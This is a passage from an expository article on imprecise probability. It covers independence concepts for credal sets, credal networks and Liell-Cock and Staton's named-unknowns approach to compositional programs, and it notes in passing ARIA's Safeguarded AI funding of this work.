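*Epistemic irrelevance* of the penny to the dime means that seeing the penny leaves the bounds on the dime unchanged. Let *a* be the penny's chance of heads, *b* the dime's chance after the penny lands heads, and *c* the dime's chance after it lands tails. All three must be between 0.4 and 0.6, but *b* and *c* may differ. The probability of a match is

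$$ab + (1-a)(1-c).$$

With *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.6, this equals 0.4 whatever *a* is, and with the two values swapped it equals 0.6. No other choice gives a value outside this range, so the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6. In the corresponding situation, someone tosses one of two dimes of unknown bias, and the penny's result determines which one. The penny can affect the dime's chance of heads, but the agent does not know in which direction.

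One thing can be irrelevant to a second even when the second is relevant to the first. In the story of the two dimes, the probability that the penny landed heads, given that the dime did, is *ab*/(*ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*). This ranges from 4/13 to 9/13, or about 0.31 to 0.69, and it has the same bounds if the dime lands tails. Seeing the dime therefore makes the agent less certain about the penny in either case.

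*Epistemic independence* requires irrelevance in both directions. It describes an agent who judges that learning about either coin would leave her bounds on the other unchanged, but will not say that the tosses are physically separate. The bounds on a match are still 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a match is 60% likely under the distribution that gives 0.3 to each matching outcome and 0.2 to each mismatch. After she sees either coin, this distribution makes the chance of heads for the other 0.4 or 0.6, as required.

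The extra requirement narrows the bounds in an example from Couso and colleagues. One urn holds five red balls, two white and three of unknown colour, and another holds three red, three white and four of unknown colour. The probability of drawing two balls of the same colour is between 0.30 and 0.70 if the first urn is irrelevant to the second, and between 0.32 and 0.68 under epistemic independence.

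*Strong independence* suits the most familiar case, where each coin has its own fixed but unknown bias, the tosses do not affect one another, and the agent knows of no link between the biases. The joint set is the convex hull of all products of a penny distribution and a dime distribution, which is the smallest convex set containing those products. Each bias is within 0.1 of 1/2, so the last term in the formula for a match is between −0.02 and 0.02, and the bounds on the probability of a match are 0.48 and 0.52. A match is least likely when one coin favours heads and the other favours tails, each by as much as possible.

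The bounds narrow further if the agent knows that both tosses are of the same coin, because *p* and *q* are then equal. A match has probability between 0.50 and 0.52, and heads followed by tails has probability between 0.24 and 0.25, whereas strong independence allows anything from 0.16 to 0.36 for heads followed by tails. Couso and colleagues call this assumption of equal probabilities repetition independence and recommend it for statistical problems with repeated trials.

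For belief functions, *random set independence* means multiplying masses. Each coin has mass 0.4 on heads, 0.4 on tails and 0.2 on the set {heads, tails}. Matches get a definite mass of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and mismatches get the same, so the bounds on the probability of a match are 0.32 and 0.68. These bounds would be right if independent draws determined whether each coin's result was already fixed, and an unknown procedure, possibly coordinated across the coins, chose any result that was not fixed.

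For some questions the choice of definition hardly matters. The probability of two heads is between 0.16 and 0.36 under random set independence, epistemic irrelevance, epistemic independence and strong independence. All four multiply the coins' separate bounds when an event specifies a result for each coin. A match is not such an event, because the result needed from one coin depends on the result of the other.

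### Properties of the products

Four properties are useful for comparing these definitions. A product is symmetric if the order of the coins makes no difference. It is associative if joining the penny and dime first, then adding a quarter, gives the same result as joining the dime and quarter first, then adding the penny. It recovers the marginals if the joint set gives back each coin's original credal set. It should also agree with ordinary independence when all probabilities are exact.

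| Product | Bounds on a match | Symmetric | Associative | Recovers marginals | Agrees with ordinary independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | [0, 1] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Epistemic irrelevance | [0.4, 0.6] | no | yes, in a fixed order | yes | yes |
| Epistemic independence | [0.4, 0.6] | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong independence | [0.48, 0.52] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

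Unknown interaction gives bounds of 0 and 1 even for two coins the agent knows are exactly fair. Epistemic irrelevance is associative if the coins stay in the same order, because under either grouping each coin's chance can take any value within its bounds, whatever the earlier coins showed.

For epistemic independence, associativity is harder to prove. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* proves it for sets of desirable gambles, and *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) gives the corresponding result for lower expectations. Both results are for finitely many outcomes. Miranda and Zaffalon found in 2015 that with infinitely many outcomes, the least committal product of lower expectations may not exist. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) uses a different definition, under which the product always exists.

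Strong independence also has all four properties and gives tighter bounds, so the choice between it and epistemic independence has to depend on something else, such as what the credal set represents. If the agent thinks there is a correct joint distribution, unknown to her, under which the coins are independent, strong independence is the natural choice. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) explains that epistemic irrelevance does not generally fit this interpretation, because the extreme points of the joint set can make the variables dependent.

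Couso and colleagues disagree among themselves about what to do when no such distribution exists. Walley prefers the epistemic definitions because they have a simple meaning in terms of bets, which is that the agent accepts the same bets on one variable whatever she learns about the other. Couso and Moral would use strong independence whenever separate physical causes produce the two results. But all three acknowledge that nobody has justified strong independence in terms of bets for cases without independent underlying random processes. Epistemic independence therefore seems the safer default when the mechanism is unclear. It may give wider bounds than necessary, but wrongly assuming strong independence may give bounds that exclude the truth.

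The cautious choice can also be useful in practice. Cozman reports laws of large numbers that hold under epistemic irrelevance alone. An agent who tosses a great many such coins can still be confident that the proportion of heads will be in or very close to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. She cannot be confident of this under unknown interaction, because all the coins might land the same way.

These four properties concern only how to place beliefs side by side. A *Markov category* is an abstract setting for probability in which one can also run uncertain processes in sequence, copy their results and discard them. Order matters again once processes run in sequence. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Lynch, 2024) notes that none of the several reasonable ways to join two credal sets meets all the conditions for a Markov category.

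### Why convexity and independence conflict

The joint set under strong independence contains distributions that are not products. One example is the average of two product distributions, one where both coins have a 0.4 chance of heads and one where both have a 0.6 chance.

| | Both heads | Only penny heads | Only dime heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chances 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
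| Both chances 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Under the average, each coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so a product would give each of the four joint outcomes probability 0.25. The average is not a product, because seeing the penny land heads raises the dime's probability of heads to 0.52. It is the belief of someone who is sure that the coins have the same bias and thinks that bias is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so she treats the penny's result as evidence about the dime.

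A convex set therefore usually cannot satisfy *strict independence*, the requirement that every distribution in the set be a product. Strong independence starts from a set that satisfies it and then adds the averages. Cozman considers this the hardest definition to justify, since it is unclear why someone should impose a condition and then add distributions that violate it. The usual defence is that adding averages changes no lower or upper expectation, because the expectation under an average of two distributions is between the expectations under each. It also cannot change which of two bets is better under every distribution in the set.

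In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) argue that averages can do harm. One of their objections concerns Levi's decision rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits any option that maximizes expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose the agent chooses one of three bets on the two coins, each of which pays 1 if it wins. She can bet on the penny landing heads for 0.50, on the penny landing tails for 0.50, or on the coins matching for 0.51.

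If the coins are independent, the match bet is never the best of the three. When the penny's chance of heads differs from 1/2 by *d*, the better penny bet has an expected gain of *d*, while the match bet has one of at most 0.2*d* − 0.01. Under the average in the table, however, the penny bets have an expected gain of zero and the match bet has one of 0.01. So the match bet is E-admissible if the set includes averages, but not if it contains only products. Choices among three options can therefore distinguish these sets even though comparisons of two options cannot.

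But permitting the match bet may not be a mistake. Its lower expectation is 0.48 − 0.51 = −0.03, while that of either penny bet is −0.10, so maximin would choose the match bet from these three whether or not the averages are included. The objection has force for someone who accepts E-admissibility and is certain that the coins are independent, but it gives a user of maximin no reason to drop convexity.

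Their other objection involves losing money. An agent knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that separate tosses are independent. She averages the distributions for 0.1 and 0.5 and sets her prices accordingly, at 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads followed by tails. An opponent sells her a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from her, for $25.50, a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the coin's chance of heads is *p*, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is

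$$-250p^2 + 150p - 12.5.$$

This is zero at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at *p* = 0.3. So if she keeps trading at these prices, she will almost certainly lose money in the long run unless the chance is exactly 0.1 or 0.5.

This argument assumes that the agent uses one average to set fair prices, at which she will both buy and sell. An agent who uses lower and upper expectations would pay at most $1 for the ticket on two heads and demand at least $37.50 for the other, so she would refuse both trades. The argument also assumes that she keeps the same prices however many tosses she sees. It is therefore a good argument against betting according to an arbitrary member of a convex set, but a much weaker one against using the set's bounds.

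Dropping convexity lets the agent represent more. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a die made to favour either 1 over 2 or 2 over 1 by a known amount. A set of two distributions represents this exactly, but its convex hull also includes a fair die, which the description rules out. The timing of averaging can also affect prices. Couso and colleagues consider two identical urns of ten balls, each with five to eight red balls and the rest white. A gamble pays 3 for red then white and 1 for two reds. Its upper expectation is 1.120 if one considers only the four possible compositions, but 1.125 if one averages them first, because averaging allows an impossible urn with seven and a half red balls.

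In exchange, the agent gives up the one-to-one correspondence between sets of distributions and lower expectations, so her buying and selling prices no longer determine her belief. She also cannot write independence as a linear constraint, because it involves products of unknown probabilities. Strong independence has the second difficulty too, since finding its lower expectations means searching over product distributions.

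### Credal networks

With many variables, the agent also has to state which ones are independent of which. A *Bayesian network* does this with a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never lead from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and it has an exact distribution for each combination of their values. Given its parents, each variable is independent of the other variables that cannot be reached from it by following the arrows. The joint distribution is then the product of these local distributions.

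A *credal network* replaces the exact local distributions with credal sets. De Bock (2017) explains in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* that there is no consensus on what independence means in this setting, so different choices produce different types of network. The *strong extension* is the convex hull of all the joint distributions obtained by multiplying one local distribution from each credal set. The *epistemic extension* is the largest joint credal set in which, once the agent knows the values of a variable's parents, learning the values of variables that are not reachable from it does not change her bounds on it.

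The penny and the dime form a small network if each has an arrow to a third variable that records whether they match. The two coins' outcomes fully determine this third variable. No path of arrows leads from either coin to the other, so the epistemic extension requires irrelevance in both directions. The lower probability of a match is 0.48 in the strong extension and 0.40 in the epistemic one, although the graph and all the local credal sets are the same. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) uses the same graph with chances between 0.4 and 0.5 and gets lower probabilities of 1/2 in the strong extension and 5/11 in the epistemic one.

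The choice of extension can change a practical conclusion. Mauá and colleagues also give a network of four variables, each 0 or 1, which one can think of as the weather yesterday and today and an instrument reading on each day. Yesterday's weather influences today's, each day's weather influences that day's reading, and only the probabilities for today's instrument are imprecise. Given that today's reading is 0, the lower probability that yesterday's reading was also 0 is 4/7 in the strong extension but 13/28 in the epistemic one. Only an agent using the strong extension can therefore conclude that a reading of 0 yesterday was more likely than not. The epistemic extension gives a lower value because it lets the behaviour of today's instrument vary, within its bounds, with yesterday's reading.

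The two extensions agree on some questions. Mauá and colleagues prove that, in chains of this kind, both extensions give the same bounds when the agent predicts the next hidden state from earlier readings, so she does not have to decide which kind of independence she means for that prediction.

The graph can also be less informative than in the exact case. In a Bayesian network, the d-separation test uses only the arrows to identify variables that must be independent. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) gives a joint credal set in which two variables pass this test but are not epistemically independent. De Bock recovers part of the test for the epistemic extension with a related condition on the graph, AD-separation, which guarantees that one group of variables is epistemically irrelevant to another.

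## Building beliefs step by step: why order matters, and how naming the unknowns repairs it

An agent often builds a belief in steps, where the result of one step affects the next. With exact probabilities, the order of unrelated steps makes no difference. Tossing a penny and then a dime gives the same joint distribution as tossing them in the reverse order. With credal sets, the order can change the resulting belief even when the steps are unrelated.

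Suppose someone sets a switch to up or down, and the agent has no idea how he decides. She also tosses a fair coin, and she wins if it lands heads with the switch up or tails with the switch down. If her model puts the switch first, she wins with probability exactly 1/2, because a fair coin matches either setting half the time. If her model puts the coin first, the standard way of chaining credal sets lets the setting depend on how the coin landed, so her probability of winning can be anything from 0 to 1.

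### Three demands on joining steps

In *Compositional Imprecise Probability: A Solution from Graded Monads and Markov Categories*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2025) ask what rules a language for building beliefs should obey. They write each belief as a short program, where *x* ← *t* means "carry out step *t* and call its result *x*" and a semicolon means "then".

Their demands come to three rules. Independent steps may be swapped:

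$$x \leftarrow t;\; y \leftarrow u;\; v \quad = \quad y \leftarrow u;\; x \leftarrow t;\; v,$$

provided that *u* does not use *x* and *t* does not use *y*. A step may be dropped if nothing uses its result:

$$x \leftarrow t;\; u \quad = \quad u,$$

provided that *u* does not use *x*. And a step that begins both branches of an if-then-else may move in front of it:

$$\text{if } b \text{ then } (x \leftarrow t;\; u) \text{ else } (x \leftarrow t;\; v) \quad = \quad x \leftarrow t;\; \text{if } b \text{ then } u \text{ else } v,$$

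provided that *b* does not use *x*.

Ordinary probability meets all three demands. Its version of the swapping rule is Fubini's theorem, which lets one average over two variables in either order. With both swapping and dropping, one can draw a model as boxes joined by arrows without saying which of two unconnected boxes comes first. Two people can then build parts of a model separately and join them without agreeing on an order.

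The rules do not hold in every programming language. If one step changes a stored value that another step reads, swapping them changes the result. Liell-Cock and Staton's language has no such steps, because a variable's value never changes once set. The third rule is part of ordinary reasoning about if-then-else, because exactly one branch will run and either way it starts with *t*. The settings that satisfy all three rules are the Markov categories mentioned earlier, with an extra condition to handle branching.

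### One unknown or two

The language has two commands that introduce uncertainty, and both return true or false. `bernoulli` tosses a fair coin. `knight`, named after Frank Knight, draws one ball from a fresh urn whose balls are marked "true" or "false" in an unknown proportion. Each urn allows only one draw, so the agent cannot learn about its contents by drawing again.

Here is a program that picks a colour.

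```
x ← knight ; z ← bernoulli ;
if z then (if x then red else green)
     else (if x then red else blue)
```

A second program is almost the same, but it makes two unknown choices.

```
x ← knight ; y ← knight ; z ← bernoulli ;
if z then (if x then red else green)
     else (if y then red else blue)
```

One can picture the coin as deciding which of two lamps to light. Each lamp shines red if its switch is on. If its switch is off, the first lamp shines green and the second shines blue. In the first program, a single switch controls both lamps, while in the second program each lamp has its own switch.

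The table gives the exact distribution for each setting of two separate switches. The last column is the expected score if red scores 0, green 10 and blue −10, as in Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper.

| First switch | Second switch | Red | Green | Blue | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −5 |
| off | on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| off | off | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

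With a single switch, only the top and bottom rows are possible. The credal set is the line segment between them, which runs from certain red to an even chance of green or blue. Green and blue are equally likely everywhere on this segment, so the expected score is exactly 0. With two switches, all four rows are possible and the credal set is a quadrilateral with the rows as its corners. The expected score can be anything from −5 to 5. An agent who uses maximin would be indifferent to playing the first game but would pay up to 5 to avoid the second.

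### The rules make the two programs equal

The two programs describe different situations, but the three demands together imply that they are equal. The derivation starts from the program with one switch and takes six steps.

1. The switch and the coin are independent, so swap them. The coin now comes first.
2. Move the switch from in front of the if-then-else into both branches. Each branch now begins with `x ← knight`.
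3. In the second branch, write *y* instead of *x* throughout. The choice of letter makes no difference.
4. Add `y ← knight` to the first branch and `x ← knight` to the second. Neither branch uses the added result, so the dropping rule, read backwards, permits this.
5. Both branches now begin with the same two steps, so move these in front of the if-then-else.
6. Swap the coin with the two switches, so that it comes last. This is the program with two switches.

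The derivation does not depend on how one represents beliefs, so any account that meets the three demands must give the two programs the same meaning, even though one has an expected score of exactly 0 and the other does not.

The problem starts after step 2, when `knight` appears once in each branch. Although only one branch will run, the notation no longer records whether both branches use the same switch. This allows steps 3 to 5 to turn one switch into two.

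A related argument gives an even more awkward result. Write *t* + *u* for a program that tosses a fair coin to choose between *t* and *u*, and *t* ⊕ *u* for one that leaves the choice to an unknown switch. It seems reasonable that *t* ⊕ *u* should equal *u* ⊕ *t*, because the agent knows no more about one position of the switch than about the other. But then

$$t \oplus u = (t \oplus u) + (t \oplus u) = (t \oplus u) + (u \oplus t) = (t + u) \oplus (u + t) = (t + u) \oplus (t + u) = t + u.$$

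The first equality adds a coin toss that makes no difference. The second swaps the switch's positions in one branch. The third moves the switch before the coin, the fourth uses the symmetry of the fair coin, and the last drops a switch that no longer affects anything. An agent who accepted every step would have to treat a completely unknown choice as a fair coin toss, and would lose the distinction between ignorance and known chance that credal sets are meant to represent.

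### The convex powerset monad

Any account that distinguishes the two programs must drop one of the rules or change the language. The standard account drops the rule that allows swapping. It uses a *monad*, a mathematical recipe for running uncertain steps in sequence, with the output of each feeding the next. A monad needs a way to treat a definite result as a special case of an uncertain one, and a way to chain steps that gives the same result however they are grouped. Joining the first two steps and then adding the third must be the same as joining the last two and putting the first in front.

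The *convex powerset monad* represents each step by a credal set for every input it might receive. To chain two steps, one chooses a distribution from the first step's credal set and, for each result that step could produce, a distribution from the second step's credal set for that result. Averaging the second distributions, weighted by the first, gives one distribution over final outcomes. The credal set for the whole consists of all distributions obtainable this way.

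Convexity matters here because without it the result can depend on how the steps are grouped, which is a separate reason from those in the debate about independence. Suppose the first step tosses a fair coin, the second ignores the result, and the third makes an unknown choice between red and green, represented by just the two distributions "certainly red" and "certainly green". Joining the first two steps leaves nothing uncertain, so adding the third gives just these two distributions. Joining the last two steps first allows the unknown choice to be red after heads and green after tails, which adds a third distribution with an even chance of each colour. If the sets are convex, both groupings give every mixture of red and green. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, describe this problem and adopt convex sets to solve it.

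But convexity does not let us swap the order of steps. In the program with one switch, the switch comes before the coin, so chaining gives the line segment. If the coin comes first, chaining lets us choose different distributions for the switch after heads and after tails. The switch can then be on for the first lamp and off for the second, and the result is the whole quadrilateral. A 2008 lemma by Bart Jacobs appears to imply that this monad allows swapping, but Liell-Cock and Staton point out that their derivation contradicts it.

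The earlier example of the penny and the dime shows the same freedom. Chaining the penny and then the dime this way bounds the probability of a match between 0.4 and 0.6, as epistemic irrelevance did.

Some alternatives give up more. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel's indexed valuations record probabilistic choices in more detail, but then even an unused coin toss makes a difference. In models based on random collections of results, an unused unknown choice makes a difference instead. In both, changing the order of a coin toss and an unknown choice can also change the result.

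### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton instead change the language so that every unknown choice has a name. Two commands with the same name refer to the same choice. In the lamp example, `knight(a)` reads switch *a* and `knight(b)` reads switch *b*.

Let *A* be the set of names in a program. Each name can be true or false, so there are $2^{|A|}$ possible settings, and $2^A$ stands for the set of all of them. Let *D*(*X*) be the set of probability distributions over the outcomes *X*. The program then stores a function from settings to distributions:

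$$T_A(X) = (2^A \to D(X)).$$

The table of lamp colours is such a function. The program with two switches stores all four rows, while the program with one switch stores two. Averaging the rows under every probability distribution over the settings recovers the credal set, which is the convex hull of the rows.

To chain two steps, one keeps their names separate. If *f* uses names from *A* and *g* uses names from *B*, the combined program uses the disjoint union of *A* and *B*, which contains both sets of names and identifies none of them with each other. For a setting *a* of the first group and *b* of the second, the probability of a final outcome *y* is

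$$(f; g)(a, b)(y) = \sum_x f(a)(x)\; g(b, x)(y),$$

where *g*(*b*, *x*) is the second step's distribution after the first step has produced *x*. This is how one chains exact probabilities, repeated for each setting. The important detail is that *b* stays the same for every *x*. An unknown choice can influence what happens after each result, but its own setting cannot depend on the result.

This structure is a *graded monad*, a monad in which each program has a label (here, its set of names) and chaining programs combines their labels. It meets all three demands. In the derivation, moving the switch into the branches now gives `knight(a)` in both. One can still rename *x* to *y* in the second branch, but *y* remains the setting of switch *a*. One can also add an unused switch *b*, but it controls neither lamp. No rule permits replacing *a* with *b* in only one branch, so the two programs stay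 different.

The argument about the fair coin fails for a similar reason. The agent can exchange the two positions of a named switch throughout a program without changing the resulting credal set, but she cannot exchange them in only one branch, and the second equality depended on doing so.

### Two theorems about named choices

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that naming the unknowns never widens the bounds. If we chain two steps with names and then compute the credal set, the result is always contained in the set we get by computing a credal set for each step and chaining these with the convex powerset monad. The segment inside the quadrilateral is an example.

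The proof also shows that the older method gives the second step a separate copy of its unknown choices for every result of the first step. Using different names after each result reproduces this in the new language. That language can therefore express the older method's bounds, but it does not impose them on a model in which the unknowns are shared. For the penny and the dime, separate names for the two biases give bounds of 0.48 and 0.52 on the probability of a match, as strong independence does.

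The tighter bounds are an improvement only if the names are right. If a single switch controls both lamps, the quadrilateral contains distributions that cannot occur, so it is better to exclude them. But if someone can see which lamp is about to light and set the switch in response, the segment leaves out some possible distributions.

Their other theorem concerns whether the names store too much information. Suppose one program gives red when switch *a* is on and green when it is off, while another does the reverse. Both have the same credal set, which contains every distribution over red and green, so one might want to treat them as equal and forget which switch position gives which colour.

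Composition rules out treating the two programs as equal. We can put each program inside a larger one that tosses a fair coin, runs the original program after heads, and reports the position of switch *a* after tails. With the first program, a bet on "red" or "off" wins after heads if the switch is on and after tails if it is off, so its probability of winning is exactly 1/2 either way. With the second program, the same bet always loses if the switch is on and always wins if it is off, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. If the original programs were equal, the larger ones would be too, but they have different credal sets.

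The maximality theorem generalizes this argument. Any further equation between programs would either equate different credal sets or break part of the compositional structure. An agent who wants to keep the three rules therefore cannot discard the names and store only each part's credal set.

The theorem does not show that naming is the only possible repair. Liell-Cock and Staton describe another way to forget some of the names, which treats two programs as equal if a single relabelling of the unknowns makes them agree for every possible input. This method breaks the rule about if-then-else, since each branch may need a different relabelling. They suggest it could still be useful in a language that does not need general branching.

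### A robot with two uncertain moves

In their 2026 paper, Liell-Cock and Staton turn the theory into a working language, IMP, which is a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. IMP has the same two kinds of choice, and each program's type lists the names of its unknowns. For example, a program for Ellsberg's urn uses one coin that gives red with probability 1/3 and one unknown choice, named "split", between green and blue.

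IMP also has a command for tossing a coin whose bias is between two limits. The command makes an unknown choice between a coin with the lower bias and one with the higher bias, then tosses the chosen coin. The unknown choice can follow any probability distribution, so the overall bias can be anything between the two limits.

Liell-Cock and Staton's main example is a robot that starts at P0, one side of a road, and tries to reach P2, the other side, by way of P1, the middle. It makes two moves, each of which takes it one point further with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Each move's chance of success has its own name, so there are four settings of the two unknowns. The paper gives the distribution for each setting.

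| Chance on first move | Chance on second move | Ends at P2 | Ends at P1 | Still at P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

In the second row, for instance, the robot ends in the middle if only the first move succeeds (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06) or only the second does (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), so the probability is 0.42. The two middle rows are the same because it doesn't matter which move has the better chance. The credal set is therefore a triangle. The robot gets across with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81, and it ends in the middle with a probability between 0.18 and 0.48.

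Stopping in the middle of a road is dangerous, so suppose that reaching the other side scores 10, stopping in the middle scores −10 and staying at the start scores 0. The expected score is −1.2 at the worst corner and 6.3 at the best. In general, these bounds cannot be calculated from the separate bounds on each position, because the extremes need not occur together. Combining the lowest probability of crossing with the highest probability of stopping in the middle gives the right lower bound here because both occur in the first row.

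For longer programs, IMP checks the names automatically. Suppose a programmer has a separate description of how the robot moves, with its own unknowns, and uses it for both moves. IMP rejects any attempt to join two steps that use the same name, and reports the duplicate before the program runs. The programmer has to tag each use differently, such as "move1" and "move2", which renames every unknown in the description. Without this check, a repeated name would be ambiguous. It could mean that both steps read the same result, or that they make separate draws with the same unknown bias.

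An unknown can also be irrelevant. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without a car and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining one. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the others, and nobody knows which he prefers. The IMP program lists this preference as an unknown, but the probability that switching wins is exactly 2/3 whichever door he prefers.

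### What the modeller has to decide

Naming the unknowns adds bookkeeping, and someone has to decide which unknowns are shared, because that cannot be worked out from the mathematics. The robot example shows how much this decision can matter.

The program with two names assumes that the second move is equally likely to succeed whether the robot is still at the start or already in the middle. This may be wrong if, for example, the unknown is how slippery the road is, because the middle may be icy when the edge is dry. A modeller could then use three names, one for the first move and one for the second move from each position. This would widen the bounds to those the convex powerset monad gives automatically.

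| | One unknown for each move | Second move has a separate unknown for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching P2 | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| Probability of ending at P1 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Expected score | −1.2 to 6.3 | −2.4 to 6.6 |

The worst case for the second model is a robot that has a high chance of moving into the middle but a low chance of moving on from it. The probability of reaching P2 is unaffected, because a robot must succeed from both positions to get there.

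If the modeller gives separate names to what is really one unknown, the bounds become wider than necessary but still include the truth, because the settings in which the separately named unknowns agree remain available. If she uses one name for unknowns that are really separate, the bounds may exclude the truth. Separate names are therefore safer when in doubt, although each extra name doubles the number of settings. IMP's check for duplicates helps when one step follows another, but not with the two lamps, because IMP accepts the program whether or not its branches share a name.

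Sharing a name also only makes two steps use the same choice from the available options, which can leave out values between those options. Suppose an agent tosses the same coin twice, and knows only that its chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. She might make one unknown choice between 0.4 and 0.6 and use the result for both tosses. The tosses then match with probability 0.52 whichever value is chosen. The program therefore misses the lower bound of 0.50 found earlier, which a fair coin reaches. Allowing every distribution over the two values still gives 0.52, because being unsure whether a coin's bias is 0.4 or 0.6 is different from knowing that it is 0.5.

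Adding 0.5 as a third option gives the right bounds on a match, but no finite list of options gives the exact credal set, because that set has a different corner for every possible bias. The same applies to a robot whose moves all share one fixed but unknown chance of success. The interval command is safe when each use has its own name, as in the robot example, but it is a poor model of one unknown quantity that affects many trials.

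This is one consequence of the theory being finite. It covers finitely many outcomes and finitely many unknown choices, so its credal sets always have finitely many corners. A program that could loop for ever, making a new unknown choice each time, would need more general sets, which Liell-Cock and Staton leave to future work. The language is also first-order, so a program can return a colour or a number but not another program. The 2025 paper left open how to do statistical inference in such a language. IMP now provides three inference methods for programs with finitely many outcomes, but none for continuous quantities.

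### Unknowns that can react

noDice, the language that Gürtler and Kaminski introduced in 2026, keeps its unknown choices unnamed. It follows the convex powerset approach, so an unknown choice can depend on earlier results but not on later ones. Their example is like the switch and the coin, but the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. If the unknown choice comes first, the two results match with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin comes first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

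Liell-Cock and Staton consider this a fault because familiar equivalences between programs no longer hold, but Gürtler and Kaminski intend it. In their main example, a plane approaches a runway while a vehicle crosses it. At each time step, the vehicle advances with probability 0.5 if it goes slowly and 0.75 if it goes fast, and nobody knows how the driver chooses the speed. A sensor reports the correct position with probability 0.9 and otherwise reports one of three positions at random. The readings place the vehicle to the left of the runway, then on it, then to the right. Given these readings, noDice computes that the vehicle is still on the runway with probability at most about 3.6%.

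A driver can see where he is and choose his speed accordingly. A safe bound has to allow for this, so the order of events matters and unnamed choices are suitable. A sealed urn or an unmeasured physical constant cannot respond to a coin toss, so named choices suit these cases. Gürtler and Kaminski distinguish unknown choices from parameters whose values are fixed at the start of a program, and Liell-Cock and Staton's names behave much more like parameters.

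Each language can simulate the other. With names, an unknown can depend on earlier events if it has a separate name for every possible history, but the number of histories may grow exponentially. In noDice, making all the unknown choices at the start prevents them from depending on later events, but Gürtler and Kaminski warn that this removes some of the structure that makes their calculations fast. The better default depends on whether more of the model's unknowns are fixed or depend on what has already happened.

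Observations cause another problem when an answer is built from parts. Gürtler and Kaminski give a program that tosses a fair coin. After heads, it returns true with probability 0.75. After tails, it runs one of two procedures, and which one is unknown. The first passes a test with probability 0.5 and returns true with probability 0.5. For the second, both probabilities are 0.05. The agent learns that the program did not fail a test, and wants to find the highest possible probability that it returned true.

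The first procedure is better on its own, with probability 1/2 against 1/20, but in the whole program it gives 2/3 while the second gives about 0.72. The second procedure fails its test so often that passing is strong evidence that the coin landed heads, and true is more likely after heads. So the best choice for one part of a program is not always the best for the whole. To avoid choosing too early, IMP carries every setting of the names through the whole program and only then adjusts the probabilities for the evidence, separately for each setting.

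### A language of diagrams, and its funders

*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) develops a graphical version of named choices. A string diagram shows each process as a box with wires for its inputs and outputs. Sarkis and Zanasi add a separate kind of wire for unknown choices, to show which boxes share an unknown. For programs built from true-or-false values, they give a list of equations from which every valid equation between diagrams follows. They also prove that their language obeys the swapping and dropping rules, and they extend it to handle evidence.

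Safeguarded AI, a programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has supported all of this work on named choices. Dalrymple, who proposed the example of the rigged coin, wrote the programme's 2024 thesis. The programme's approach to making AI systems safe relies on world models, which are explicit mathematical models of a system's surroundings used to check the effects of its actions. A realistic world model would need many separately built parts, and some of its quantities would have no well-founded probability. Imprecise probability was a prominent topic at ARIA's workshops in 2023 and 2024, where Liell-Cock and Staton discussed it with Dalrymple, Kosoy and Lynch, among others. The IMP paper of August 2026 also acknowledges the programme's support, but its examples are still puzzles and small robots rather than world models of realistic size.

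## Updating a set of distributions on evidence

When an agent with a single distribution learns something, she drops the states that the evidence rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. An agent with a credal set can do this to every distribution in it. She can also discard the distributions that gave the evidence a low probability. These approaches can lead to very different beliefs.

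### The generalized Bayes rule

The *generalized Bayes rule* conditions every distribution in the credal set on the evidence and keeps them all. If the evidence *B* has positive lower probability, the lower expectation of a gamble *f* becomes

$$\underline{E}(f \mid B) = \min_{p \in P} \frac{E_p(1_B f)}{p(B)},$$

where $1_B$ is 1 if *B* happens and 0 otherwise. The upper expectation is the corresponding maximum.

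In an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a family has a human child, who is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and an adopted alien child, whose probability *a* of being a boy could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent learns that at least one of them is a boy. The probability that both are boys is *a*/2, and the probability that at least one is a boy is (1 + *a*)/2, so the conditional probability that both are boys is *a*/(1 + *a*), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. If the second child were also human, *a* would be 1/2 and the answer would be the textbook value of 1/3.

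One can also define the rule through bets. The lower conditional expectation is the price μ that solves

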